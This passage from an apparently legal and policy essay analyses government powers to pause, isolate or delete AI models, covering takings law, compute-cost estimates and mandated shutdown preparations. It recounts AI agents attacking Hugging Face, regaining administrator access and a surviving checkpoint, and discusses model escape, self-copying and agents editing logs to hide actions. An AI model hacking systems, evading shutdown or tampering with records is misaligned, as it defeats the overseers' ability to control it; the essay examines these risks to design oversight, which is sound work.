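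On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the designation under the statute covering sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that manipulation doesn't require bad intent. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the court's reasoning that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company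 that openly built restrictions into its product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to one, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

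The designation is a better example of lasting damage than the June suspension. Hegseth imposed it immediately because he considered it urgent, but the appeals court took almost seven months to rule. By then the 180-day deadline for removing the models had passed. A contractor who had replaced Claude with a competitor's model would not have to switch back if Anthropic eventually won.

Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. On revenue of $35 billion over the year to September, that is under $350 million. If the estimate is right, most of the loss must come from contractors, private customers and deals that Anthropic never got to sign.

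### Drilling rigs and robotaxis

The 2010 Gulf of Mexico drilling moratorium lasted longer than the Fable suspension and did more visible damage. In late May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to work at 33 deepwater rigs. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the industry, sued. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, a federal judge blocked the moratorium on 22 June because the department hadn't justified such a broad ban. Salazar said the same day that he would issue a new one, so operators had little reason to restart. He issued it on 12 July.

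He lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early. But companies still needed permits under new safety rules, and the department took until the end of February 2011 to approve the first one for the kind of deepwater well it had halted. The practical stoppage therefore lasted about nine months, though the moratorium was formally in force for less than five. By then, some owners had sent their rigs to work off Africa.

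The moratorium wasn't the only cause. The spill would have led to stricter rules and slower permits even if Salazar hadn't stopped any drilling. Seahawk Drilling worked in shallow water, where the six-month moratorium didn't apply, and it blamed slow permits for its bankruptcy in February 2011.

The robotaxi company Cruise never recovered from its suspension. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars weren't safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no set length, though Cruise could still test cars with a driver on board.

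Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. A year after that, its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

The suspension contributed to Cruise's failure, since it closed the company's most important market while its rival Waymo kept carrying passengers. But the crash and Cruise's conduct afterwards would have hurt the company anyway. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. It had also been losing large sums before the crash, and General Motors might eventually have stopped funding it even without the suspension. A company with healthy finances and the regulators' trust might have survived the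 same order.

Cruise had only one service, while Anthropic could keep selling its older models. A judge should therefore have to review an order sooner if it suspends a company's only product than if it suspends one of several models. Even the usual 14 days before review may be too long for a small developer.

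## Must the government pay for a training run it pauses?

A start-up with one product might survive a 14-day halt if the government paid for the lost time. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Lawyers call an act that triggers this duty a taking, and even one that lasts a few weeks can qualify. But under present law, a developer would probably get nothing for a short pause in training, though it would get rent if the government took over its machines for the same two weeks.

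Whether the government must pay depends mainly on possession. If the government occupies property, or makes the owner let someone else in, courts generally treat this as a physical taking, and the government must pay even if it is brief. If the government only restricts what owners may do with their property, a court weighs several factors, and the owner usually loses.

### When the government takes possession

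In November 1942 the US Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha to wash clothes for its own personnel, and it kept the plant until March 1946. Most of the 180 employees stayed, but the company had no other way to serve its ordinary customers. A jury awarded it $70,000 a year in rent, plus $45,776 for damage beyond normal wear. The U.S. Supreme Court approved both sums in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The company had instead asked for any fall in the plant's market value, but the Court pointed out that a plant may be worth as much on its return as when the government took it, so owners would often get nothing.

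The Court also held, by five votes to four, that the company could claim for its lost customers. The company couldn't sensibly set up a second laundry while waiting to get the first one back, so the Army had in effect taken over its trade. The dissenters objected that the Army served only its own people and had no use for those customers. Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, based compensation on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, but he required solid evidence that a buyer would have paid for the customer list.

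A physical taking doesn't guarantee a large payment. The government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine from May to October 1943 to avert a strike. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the mine lost $36,128.96 in that time, but the company was awarded only $2,241.26, the part of the loss caused by a wage increase the government required.

More recent rulings have widened what counts as a physical taking. In September 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention barred landlords from evicting tenants who couldn't pay their rent, to slow the spread of COVID-19. With extensions, the ban lasted nearly a year. In the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), two of three judges let landlords sue for compensation. They relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court found a physical taking in a rule that let union organizers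 onto private farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The judges thought that making an owner house a tenant who doesn't pay was no less intrusive. They decided only that the landlords had a valid claim to argue, and didn't rule that the government owed them a particular sum.

An order to preserve a suspended training run could bind a cloud company as well as the developer. If the developer stopped paying and the cloud company still had to keep the developer's data on its machines, the cloud company would be in much the same position as the landlords in the eviction case.

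The government also argued that it owed nothing because the CDC never had the legal power to ban evictions. The Federal Circuit rejected this, reasoning that an unlawful order can still lead to payment if officials issued it in good faith as part of their normal duties and Congress hadn't clearly prohibited it. A developer could therefore have a claim even if a court later struck down the order pausing its training run.

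The exception for clear prohibitions could leave developers without compensation for the clearest violations of the two-tier rule. Suppose Congress expressly barred officials from deleting weights without a vote, and an official deleted some anyway. Because the official violated an explicit prohibition, the developer would probably have no takings claim. To ensure compensation in such cases, Congress would have to give developers a separate right to damages.

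### When the government only orders a stop

In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, partly in the hope that their miners would move to copper mines. Owners had seven days to stop new work and 60 days to stop everything except the maintenance needed to keep the mines safe and accessible. The order lasted until June 1945. Several companies sued, and the government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million if they won.

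The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the mine owners in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), because the government had never occupied, used or taken possession of the mines. Justice Harlan dissented. He thought the right to payment shouldn't depend on whether officials had planted a flag on the premises, since the order stopped the mines as completely as a seizure would have.

This is the closest precedent for a pause at a checkpoint, where the developer keeps its machines and can maintain them but can't use them for the run. However, the case arose from a world war, and in peacetime a court might be less willing to excuse the government from paying.

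Courts now judge most restrictions by three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), a dispute over a plan to build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal:

- how much the restriction costs the owner
- how far it upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested
- what kind of government action it is.

Landowners near Lake Tahoe tried to avoid this test. A planning agency had banned building there for 32 months while it prepared rules to protect the lake, and the landowners argued that a ban on all building must be a taking for as long as it lasts. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The majority considered the property over its whole life, not just the 32 months. It also feared that automatic liability would push planners into hasty decisions,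 and it thought that such an important change in the law should come from legislators. But it suggested that courts should be especially sceptical of a moratorium that lasts more than a year.

Rehnquist (2002), in *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III*, argued that ordinary delays, such as a wait for a building permit, were different because owners have always held property subject to them. A developer could adapt his argument by saying that nobody buys processors expecting an official to switch them off. That argument would weaken once a statute provided for such orders, since later investors would know the risk.

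If a court finds a taking, the government must pay even if it lifts the restriction. The Supreme Court held this in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), after the county barred a church from rebuilding a campground that a flood had destroyed. The church still received no compensation, because a California court later decided that the ban, which protected people from floods, wasn't a taking.

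A temporary act can also do permanent damage. Between 1993 and 2000, the Army Corps of Engineers changed its releases from a dam and repeatedly flooded a state-owned forest in Arkansas, killing many trees. In *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that temporary flooding can be a taking, depending on how long it lasts, how severe and foreseeable the damage is, and what the owner could reasonably expect. A developer could cite the case if officials cut the power to a cluster and foreseeably destroyed work that engineers could have saved.

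### Four orders against a developer

| Order | Would the government have to pay? | Closest case | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training for 14 days | Probably not | *Central Eureka* | Whether a start-up with a single run could show a severe enough loss |
| Isolate a cluster | Probably not, if the operator disconnects it | *Tahoe-Sierra* | Whether officials who stay to guard the cables are occupying the site |
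| Use the cluster for government work | Almost certainly | *Kimball Laundry* | How to value lost customers |
| Hand over the weights | Probably | *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* | What a copy is worth if the agency keeps it secret |

The *Penn Central* factors mostly favour the government if the halt to training is short. If processors last four years, 14 days is about 1 percent of their working life. The government would also be acting to prevent harm rather than to gain something for itself. A year-long pause would take up a quarter of the processors' life and be much harder to defend.

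Isolating a cluster could become a physical taking if officials did the work themselves. *Cedar Point* allows some inspections, and entry to avert an imminent danger, without treating them as takings. An official who unplugged a cable and left would probably not cause a taking, but one who kept control of the building for two weeks might.

Other customers on an isolated cluster would have a weak claim to compensation. In 1923 the Supreme Court ruled against a company that lost a valuable steel contract when the government requisitioned the mill's output. The Court reasoned that the government had taken the steel, and that the loss of the contract was only a consequence of that taking. A business whose software ran on the cluster could therefore lose more than the cluster's owner and still receive nothing.

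Handing over weights is more like giving up a trade secret than lending a machine. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides. The company could seek compensation if the agency disclosed data submitted while a statute promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted without that promise.

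A legislature might therefore try to avoid paying by announcing that anyone who sells a frontier model must give the government a copy on request. It is uncertain whether this would work. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to surrender, and it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit given in exchange for part of the crop. A court would have to decide whether to treat permission to sell AI models the same way, or as a special benefit like permission to sell pesticides.

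Valuing the copy would also be difficult. The developer might have lost very little if the agency kept the weights secret and never ran them, but it could lose most of the model's value if the agency leaked them.

The government might not have to pay for a model it deletes. As Japanese troops approached Manila at the end of 1941, the US Army demolished oil depots there so the Japanese couldn't use them. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that the government didn't have to pay for the depots, relying partly on an old rule that officials may pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading without paying the owner. The government could make a similar argument if it deleted a model that was about to escape, although a court might limit *Caltex* to wartime.

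American law could make the government pay for borrowing a cluster for two weeks but not for destroying a model. That would give officials who worry about compensation costs no reason to prefer the reversible measure.

### What two idle weeks are worth

Suppose an order idles 100,000 processors that would each rent for $2 an hour. The lost rental value is 100,000 × 24 × $2, or $4.8 million a day, and $67.2 million over 14 days.

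Two dollars an hour is too low for late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for completed rentals of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the newer B200 at $3.68 in April. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) found a median advertised price of $5.45 for the newest group of chips in November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the highest figure, $9.52 for a B200, but this is an implied price, not an average of actual rentals.

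| Price measure | Dollars per hour | 100,000 processors for 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | 2.00 | $67 million |
| H100, completed rentals | 2.74 | $92 million |
| H100, advertised | 3.53 | $119 million |
| B200, composite of market prices | 3.68 | $124 million |
| Newest chips, advertised | 5.45 | $183 million |
| B200, implied | 9.52 | $320 million |

A developer renting 100,000 chips for years would probably negotiate a discount from the advertised prices. But for one of the largest contracts, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports a price of $1.25 billion a month, or about $575 million for 14 days. If an order idled all of that capacity, Anthropic might still owe SpaceX the rent.

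The calculation also assumes that the processors sit idle during the pause. An order that suspended one named run would leave the developer free to use them for something else, such as serving customers. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand chip capacity as sold out from February to April 2026, so a developer might easily have found other work for its processors. The rental value would then overstate the loss on them.

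Even if the government had to pay, the payment would leave out the largest losses. Idle researchers draw salaries, customers may leave, and rivals may catch up. *Kimball Laundry* gives some support to a claim for lost customers, but only after a physical taking. A claim for a lost lead would be harder to prove, because the developer would have to show what a buyer would have paid for two more weeks ahead of its rivals.

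### Should payment be automatic?

Congress could promise to compensate developers for every pause, even when the Fifth Amendment doesn't require it. This would make a pause closer to reversible, because developers would bear less of the loss, and it would help small developers most.

Payment could also correct officials' tendency to treat a pause as free. Suppose a dangerous run would do $1 billion of damage and a pause costs $67.2 million. The pause is worthwhile only if the run has more than a 6.7 percent chance of being dangerous. An official whose agency has to pay is more likely to wait for that much evidence.

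Careful officials may also fail to act. Law360 reports that Judge Dyk, who dissented in the eviction case, warned that the "specter of takings liability" would change how agencies weigh their actions. An agency pays the whole bill for a pause but gets little credit for preventing a disaster. If officials counted only a tenth of the damage a pause would avert, they would wait until the probability of danger reached 67 percent before ordering one.

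The effect of payment on officials depends on whose money it is. The Treasury normally pays successful takings claims against the United States from a general fund, so the agency that issued the order may not notice the cost. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that officials respond more to political pressure than to financial costs. Charging the agency's own budget would restrain it more, but would also make Dyk's concern more serious. It might be better to have the Treasury pay and require the agency to publish the cost of each order and explain it to Congress.

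Compensation would also change how developers behave. The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in 1984 that landowners who expect full compensation invest too much in land that the government may later need. Likewise, a developer that expected full payment for a halted run would have less reason to avoid runs that officials might have to halt, but also less reason to hide alarming test results. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for flocks it orders destroyed because of bird flu, partly so that they report outbreaks quickly. Since the end of 2024, it has required some farms to pass a biosecurity audit before receiving payment.

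In North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, the law on public order authorities compensates people harmed by an official's order only if the official acted against someone who wasn't responsible for the danger or the order was unlawful. People harmed by an unlawful order are compensated even if the official wasn't at fault. The law covers lost profits beyond ordinary earnings only where refusing them would cause undue hardship. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has also allowed claims by people who merely appeared to be a danger, provided they weren't to blame for the appearance.

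Under a rule like Germany's, a cloud company could recover its losses if officials isolated its cluster because of a customer's model. A developer that had ignored its own safety tests would get nothing. A developer whose harmless model set off a false alarm would get its ordinary earnings, which is more than American law would probably give it. The rule is harsher on a careful developer whose model turns out to be dangerous, because German law generally holds owners responsible for dangerous property even when they are not at fault.

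In an AI case, investigators might need months to decide who was responsible, and a small company could go bankrupt while waiting. The government could pay the rental value of the idle processors at once and reclaim it if a court later found the developer responsible. The government would sometimes fail to get the money back, but $67 million is a small loss compared with the harm an emergency order is meant to prevent.

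## What if waiting is the choice that cannot be undone?

Paying $67 million for a pause makes sense only if the pause comes in time and holds. Officials who wait for more evidence may allow harm that no later order can undo. They cannot recall a model's weights once a thief has copied them or a developer has published them, find every machine to which an AI system has copied itself, or contain a pathogen that someone engineered with a model's help and then released.

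The two-tier rule partly answers this objection, because officials can suspend a model immediately instead of waiting. The objection still has force if officials treat doing nothing as the safe default, or if only a permanent measure would contain the danger.

### Irreversibility on both sides

Economists met the same problem in climate policy. Leaving a forest alone keeps both choices open, but with greenhouse gases, waiting and acting are both hard to undo. Waiting lets carbon dioxide build up, which is hard to remove later, while acting makes companies buy equipment to cut emissions, and they can't get the money back if the damage turns out to be small. Kolstad (1996) analysed this tension in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. The prospect of learning more is a reason to emit less now, but also a reason to invest less in pollution control now.

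A temporary measure can ease the tension. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* applies the problem to a model of the climate and the economy, and suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two societies that face the same risk from a possibly toxic product. Only one expects scientists to learn more about the risk. That society has a reason to wait before cutting back, because it can later decide how much to cut based on what scientists have learned. But if it waits, it will have consumed more of the product by then and will face a larger risk, which is a reason to cut back now.

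Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. If v(x) is the value people get from consuming x, their risk aversion is −v″/v′ and their prudence, which determines how much they save against an uncertain future, is −v‴/v″. The prospect of better information justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In a common family of functions v, a number γ sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Risk aversion is then γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition holds only if γ is less than 1. Climate economists commonly assume that γ is between 1 and 2, and when it is above 1, the prospect of learning is a reason to do less prevention now.

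This result concerns only the effect of expecting to learn. A large enough danger justifies early action whatever the value of γ. The model also assumes that damage grows gradually with consumption, whereas a thief can copy an AI model's weights in an afternoon.

The theory removes any automatic preference for waiting or for acting. Gollier and Treich (2012) conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that the advice to stay flexible under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" once other effects are taken into account. Their earlier paper, *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (2003), explains why a competitive economy is unlikely to produce precautionary policies by itself. If the same is true of AI developers racing each other, officials who do nothing are accepting whatever level of risk the race produces.

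### Which losses of control are permanent

Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The first group includes training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing its weights, and releasing a system that can run without people. The reversible group includes AI companies' political influence and countries' refusal to accept inspections. Some of these judgements are open to dispute. Political influence, for instance, can last for decades.

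Better algorithms are also in the first group. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one might take about 11,000 in two years at the slower rate, and only 28 at the faster. The danger therefore grows during a long suspension of one company's training run, because it gets easier for someone else to train the same kind of model. A short suspension has much less of this problem, since the computing needed would fall by only 4 to 15 percent over 14 days.

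Barnett's argument supports early action but gives little support to fast deletion, because copies of the model might survive. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, he would want someone, at a minimum, to monitor what the developer runs and keep watching for leaks, but he would much rather nobody trained the model. The measures he wants now include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and requiring developers to report what their models can do. A legislature could adopt all of these through ordinary laws.

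If Barnett is right, completing a training run can be the irreversible step, and suspending the run leaves open the choice of whether to finish it. This is a good reason to let officials suspend training quickly. The order has to come early, though, because a checkpoint saved near the end of a run is almost the finished model, and the developer would have to guard it just as carefully.

### When deletion wins

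In the earlier example, leaving a dangerous model running cost $1 billion, deleting a model cost $200 million, and suspending it for a week cost $5 million. The suspension prevented all the damage and revealed whether the model was dangerous. Suppose instead that the probability of danger is 0.3 and the suspension prevents only half of the $1 billion loss, perhaps because someone might steal the weights during the week.

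Letting the model run now has an expected loss of 0.3 × $1,000 million = $300 million. Suspending it has an expected loss of $5 million + 0.3 × ($500 million + $200 million) = $215 million, because a dangerous model still does half its damage before the official deletes it. Deleting it immediately costs $200 million, $15 million less than suspending it, so the irreversible action has the lowest expected loss.

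The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| What the official assumes | Let it run | Delete now | Suspend, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension prevents all the loss | 300 | 200 | 65 |
| Suspension prevents half the loss | 300 | 200 | 215 |
| A tighter suspension costs 25 and prevents 70 percent | 300 | 200 | 175 |
| A thief already has a copy, so suspension and deletion each prevent only half | 300 | 350 | 215 |

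To rely on the second row, the official would have to know that the probability of danger is above 28 percent, that the suspension would prevent less than 55 percent of the loss, and that deletion would prevent at least 95 percent of it. The official can estimate the first two figures only roughly. The third would require knowing that no other copy exists, which Barnett says nobody can verify.

The official also has to know why the suspension would fail. Deletion helps if it happens before a thief steals the weights. After a theft, it destroys the developer's model and leaves the thief's, which is worse than doing nothing, as the last row shows. Before deleting anything, the official should ask whether a better suspension is available. In this example, spending up to $50 million on guards, disconnected machines and encryption would be worthwhile if that raised the share of the loss prevented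 to 70 percent.

The case for deletion becomes much stronger as the potential damage grows. If a dangerous model would cause a loss of $100 billion, and the other figures stay the same, deletion is the better choice once it prevents about half a percentage point more of the damage than suspension does. At that scale, losing a $200 million model hardly matters, and the official should choose whichever measure is more likely to contain the danger. That may still be suspension, because engineers who keep a model under guard can look for missing copies, test defences against them, and perhaps find a leak that a hasty deletion would have hidden.

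### Would a reversible order have been enough in July?

The dates of the Hugging Face intrusion allow a rough test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July, although some accounts start it on 11 July. The later dates come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | What happened | What an official could have done |
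|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Help Hugging Face, but not stop the unknown source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The same |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI revealed unusual activity, and agents in another test regained administrator access to its systems | Isolate the cluster, if OpenAI had reported the alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and blocked the test | Suspend the models and isolate the cluster |
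| 23 July | OpenAI had shut down the work using the models and locked their weights | Check that it had done so |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives | The same |
| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint | Order a search for others |

During the attack, neither a power to delete models nor a power to suspend them would have helped, because nobody yet knew whose agents were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the intruder's way in, replaced the stolen credentials, and reported the incident to law enforcement. Requiring developers to report alerts like OpenAI's would have been more useful than any new power to stop a system.

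A suspension would have helped most from 20 July. OpenAI took another five days to stop all training and inference of the main model, and a government order might have shortened that delay. The company used measures it could undo. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, and didn't mention deleting it. No published account describes a further attack by the model after that, so the reversible measures seem to have been enough once OpenAI knew what to stop.

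An early deletion could have done harm. OpenAI made the connection partly because its staff had preserved files from an outside account that the agents used, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. An order to erase everything on 19 July might have destroyed that evidence. And if an official had ordered the model's deletion on 23 July, the company could have reported in good faith that it had complied while a checkpoint from the same family, not found until 29 July, was still running.

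However, the incident is a weak test of the worst cases. The agents took some internal data that Hugging Face can't get back, but the company could replace the credentials and rebuild its machines. If the agents had copied a dangerous model's weights to computers around the world, a suspension or deletion on 20 July would have come too late.

### Culls, firebreaks and hijacked aircraft

In some emergencies, the law does let officials destroy property quickly. During the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, vets slaughtered more than six million animals. The virus can spread before an animal looks ill, so a delay of days could let it infect many more farms. From late March, officials aimed to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours and those on neighbouring farms within 48. The law let them kill animals exposed to infection as well as sick ones, and Parliament widened the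 power the next year.

The epidemic also shows how much harm delaying a reversible measure can do. Vets confirmed the first case on 20 February, but the government didn't ban livestock movements nationwide until 23 February. By then, infected sheep had passed through markets to farms across the country. An official inquiry later recommended an immediate ban in any future outbreak. But the ban also had permanent effects, because farmers couldn't move animals to food or shelter, and around two million of the animals slaughtered were killed for that reason.

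Researchers still disagree about whether vets needed to kill so many healthy animals on neighbouring farms, since the epidemic was probably near its peak when that policy began. But at least everyone understood how culling worked. Vets could count the animals on a farm, and a dead flock couldn't infect another. Nobody can count the copies of a model in the same way, and deleting one does nothing to the others.

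Firebreaks are another example. In 1666, the Lord Mayor of London hesitated to pull down houses in the path of a fire, reportedly because he worried about who would pay to rebuild them, and most of the old city burned. In San Francisco in 1906, crews dynamited buildings to stop the fires that followed the earthquake, and some of the explosions started new ones. Officials can therefore do permanent harm by waiting or by destroying things without knowing how. The nearest thing to a firebreak in a data centre is cutting a cluster's outside connections, which engineers can restore.

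Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. Pilots first had to try milder steps, such as forcing the aircraft off course. On 15 February 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck the power down. It held that the constitution didn't let the federal government use military weapons in this way, and that killing innocent passengers to save others violated the passengers' right to life and human dignity. The judges also doubted that anyone on the ground could reliably know, in the few minutes available, what was happening on board.

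The dignity argument bears on some of the extreme measures suggested against an escaped AI system, though not on deleting a model, which kills nobody directly. Barnett mentions a study by RAND, an American research organization, of using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground and of trying to shut down the global internet. Either could kill people who depend on hospitals and power grids. The pulses might not even work, since some data centres are shielded against them. No emergency exception should let an official order either measure.

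The judges' doubt about the facts also applies to AI, since an official with an alarming test result may know as little about a model as the minister would know about the aircraft. But the official can usually suspend the model before deciding what to do, whereas the aircraft keeps flying while the minister decides.

### An exception with two approvals

A legislature could add a narrow exception to the two-tier rule. An official could take an irreversible step at once if the official showed that no reversible measure would work and two people independently approved the step. One approver could be a judge and the other the head of a technical agency. Neither should report to the official or to the other.

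Suppose each of the two approvers wrongly accepts one in ten unjustified requests. If their mistakes are independent, only one in a hundred would get past both. If they rely on the same briefing from the same official, the figure could stay at one in ten. Each approver should therefore have separate technical advisers, see the original evidence, and hear from the developer's engineers unless the developer is a suspect.

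The second signature also makes officials more likely to fail to act when they should. If each approver wrongly refuses one in ten justified requests, about 19 in a hundred will be refused. Because the suspension stays in force after a refusal, the loss is only the extra damage that a permanent measure would have prevented. That is about $15 million in the changed example, but it could be more than $1 billion if the stakes were $100 billion and the suspension let through clearly more harm than a deletion would.

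Getting two signatures takes time too, perhaps several hours at night. Germany has accepted a longer delay in a more urgent setting. In 2013, its Constitutional Court ruled that the whole cabinet must decide whether to use the armed forces in a disaster of this kind, and that the defence minister may not decide alone even when time is short.

Nobody can prove in a few hours that no reversible measure would work. A better test would require the official to list each first-tier measure, explain why it would fail, and explain why destruction wouldn't fail for the same reason. The last requirement would expose the flaw in deleting a model that a thief has already copied, since the thief would still have the copy.

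Deleting weights would almost never pass this test. Anyone who can delete a file can usually encrypt it instead and send the key somewhere safe, as OpenAI's handling of its own model suggests. A court could split the key among several holders so that no single thief or official could use it. Deletion would be better only if the key were also at serious risk.

The exception is more plausible for equipment. Suppose a dangerous system is running in a data centre whose operators have lost control of the system or won't let anyone in. Officials have tried to cut it off from outside and failed, and they can now stop it only by destroying the cables and backup generators. That would erase any unsaved work and might ruin expensive machines, but a day's delay could let the system spread. Two approvers could judge this case quickly, because engineers can tell them which switches officials can't reach.

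A statute should therefore limit the exception to destroying named equipment, and to deleting weights in the rare case where encryption can't protect them. It shouldn't cover nationalization or giving an agency a copy of a model, since neither would stop a system that an isolation order couldn't stop.

Leaving the exception out wouldn't necessarily prevent officials from acting. In 2007, the year after the German ruling, Defence Minister Franz Josef Jung said he would still order a hijacked aircraft shot down if he saw no other way to protect people. An official who acted under an exception would at least need two other people to agree beforehand and have to provide written reasons for a court to examine afterwards.

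## Can developers be made to build the means of shutdown in advance?

Officials can order a narrow, reversible measure only if engineers have already made it possible. They are most likely to need an exception for drastic action when nobody has built a milder way to stop a system. Anthropic had the same problem on a smaller scale in June 2026, when it cut off all users because it couldn't single out the foreign ones.

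Legislatures have imposed this kind of duty before. Perez notes that in 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. Modern rules for chemical plants also require operators to maintain their shutdown systems and show that they are adequate. Unlike a train's brakes, which belong to one railroad, the means of stopping an AI system may belong to several companies.

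### What has to exist beforehand

| Preparation | What goes wrong without it | How an inspector could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved checkpoints, with everything needed to resume | A pause destroys work | Resume a run from one |
| Inventory of copies | A model keeps running somewhere else | Search for unlisted copies |
| Separable access controls | Stopping one function or group means stopping everything | Disable one function and check that the rest still work |
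| Fallback services | Hospitals and utilities lose something they need | Move a test customer to the fallback |
| Preserved logs | Nobody can establish what the system did | Run a known task and look for it in the logs |
| Named people able to act | An order arrives and nobody on duty can carry it out | Telephone them at night |
| Rehearsals | Staff discover the faults during the emergency | Time an unannounced drill |
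| Tested restart | The stop outlasts the order | Stop and restart a test copy |

The inventory matters because a developer can overlook a copy of a model during a shutdown. In July, OpenAI found an extra checkpoint days after shutting down the main model. Logs also need protection from the system, because an agent that can edit its own records can hide what it did. Perez wants institutions to keep offline copies of essential records where no agent can reach them, and to practise restoring the records from those copies.

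Separable controls could be misused. To sort its users by nationality, a developer would have to collect identity documents, and an official could then order it to cut off a disfavoured group. Requiring controls by function, account and type of customer would be safer. An official could then disable a model's hacking abilities while hospitals kept using it to schedule operations.

People may not use a shutdown switch even when there is one. Perez cites a finding that pilots break off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. Publicity may help. After the death on the escalator near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the stop button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though that is only one case.

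Staff also need the authority to order a shutdown. After a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge order one. An AI developer could likewise let the engineer on duty stop a model without waiting for an executive.

Where several companies run parts of one system, Perez wants all of them bound by a plan for interrupting it that is made before deployment. Voluntary cooperation is fragile. The antivirus companies, internet registries and others that worked together against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, couldn't force any member to act, because that member would have quit.

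### Missing authority and missing capacity

A duty to prepare would help where nobody is able to stop a system, but not where people lack only the authority to stop it. The best available evidence on how often each happens is Perez's coding of incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately recorded whether AI was central to each harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand and decided many of the hard cases himself.

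A stop counted only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016, a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez did not record this as a stop because the harm had already happened.

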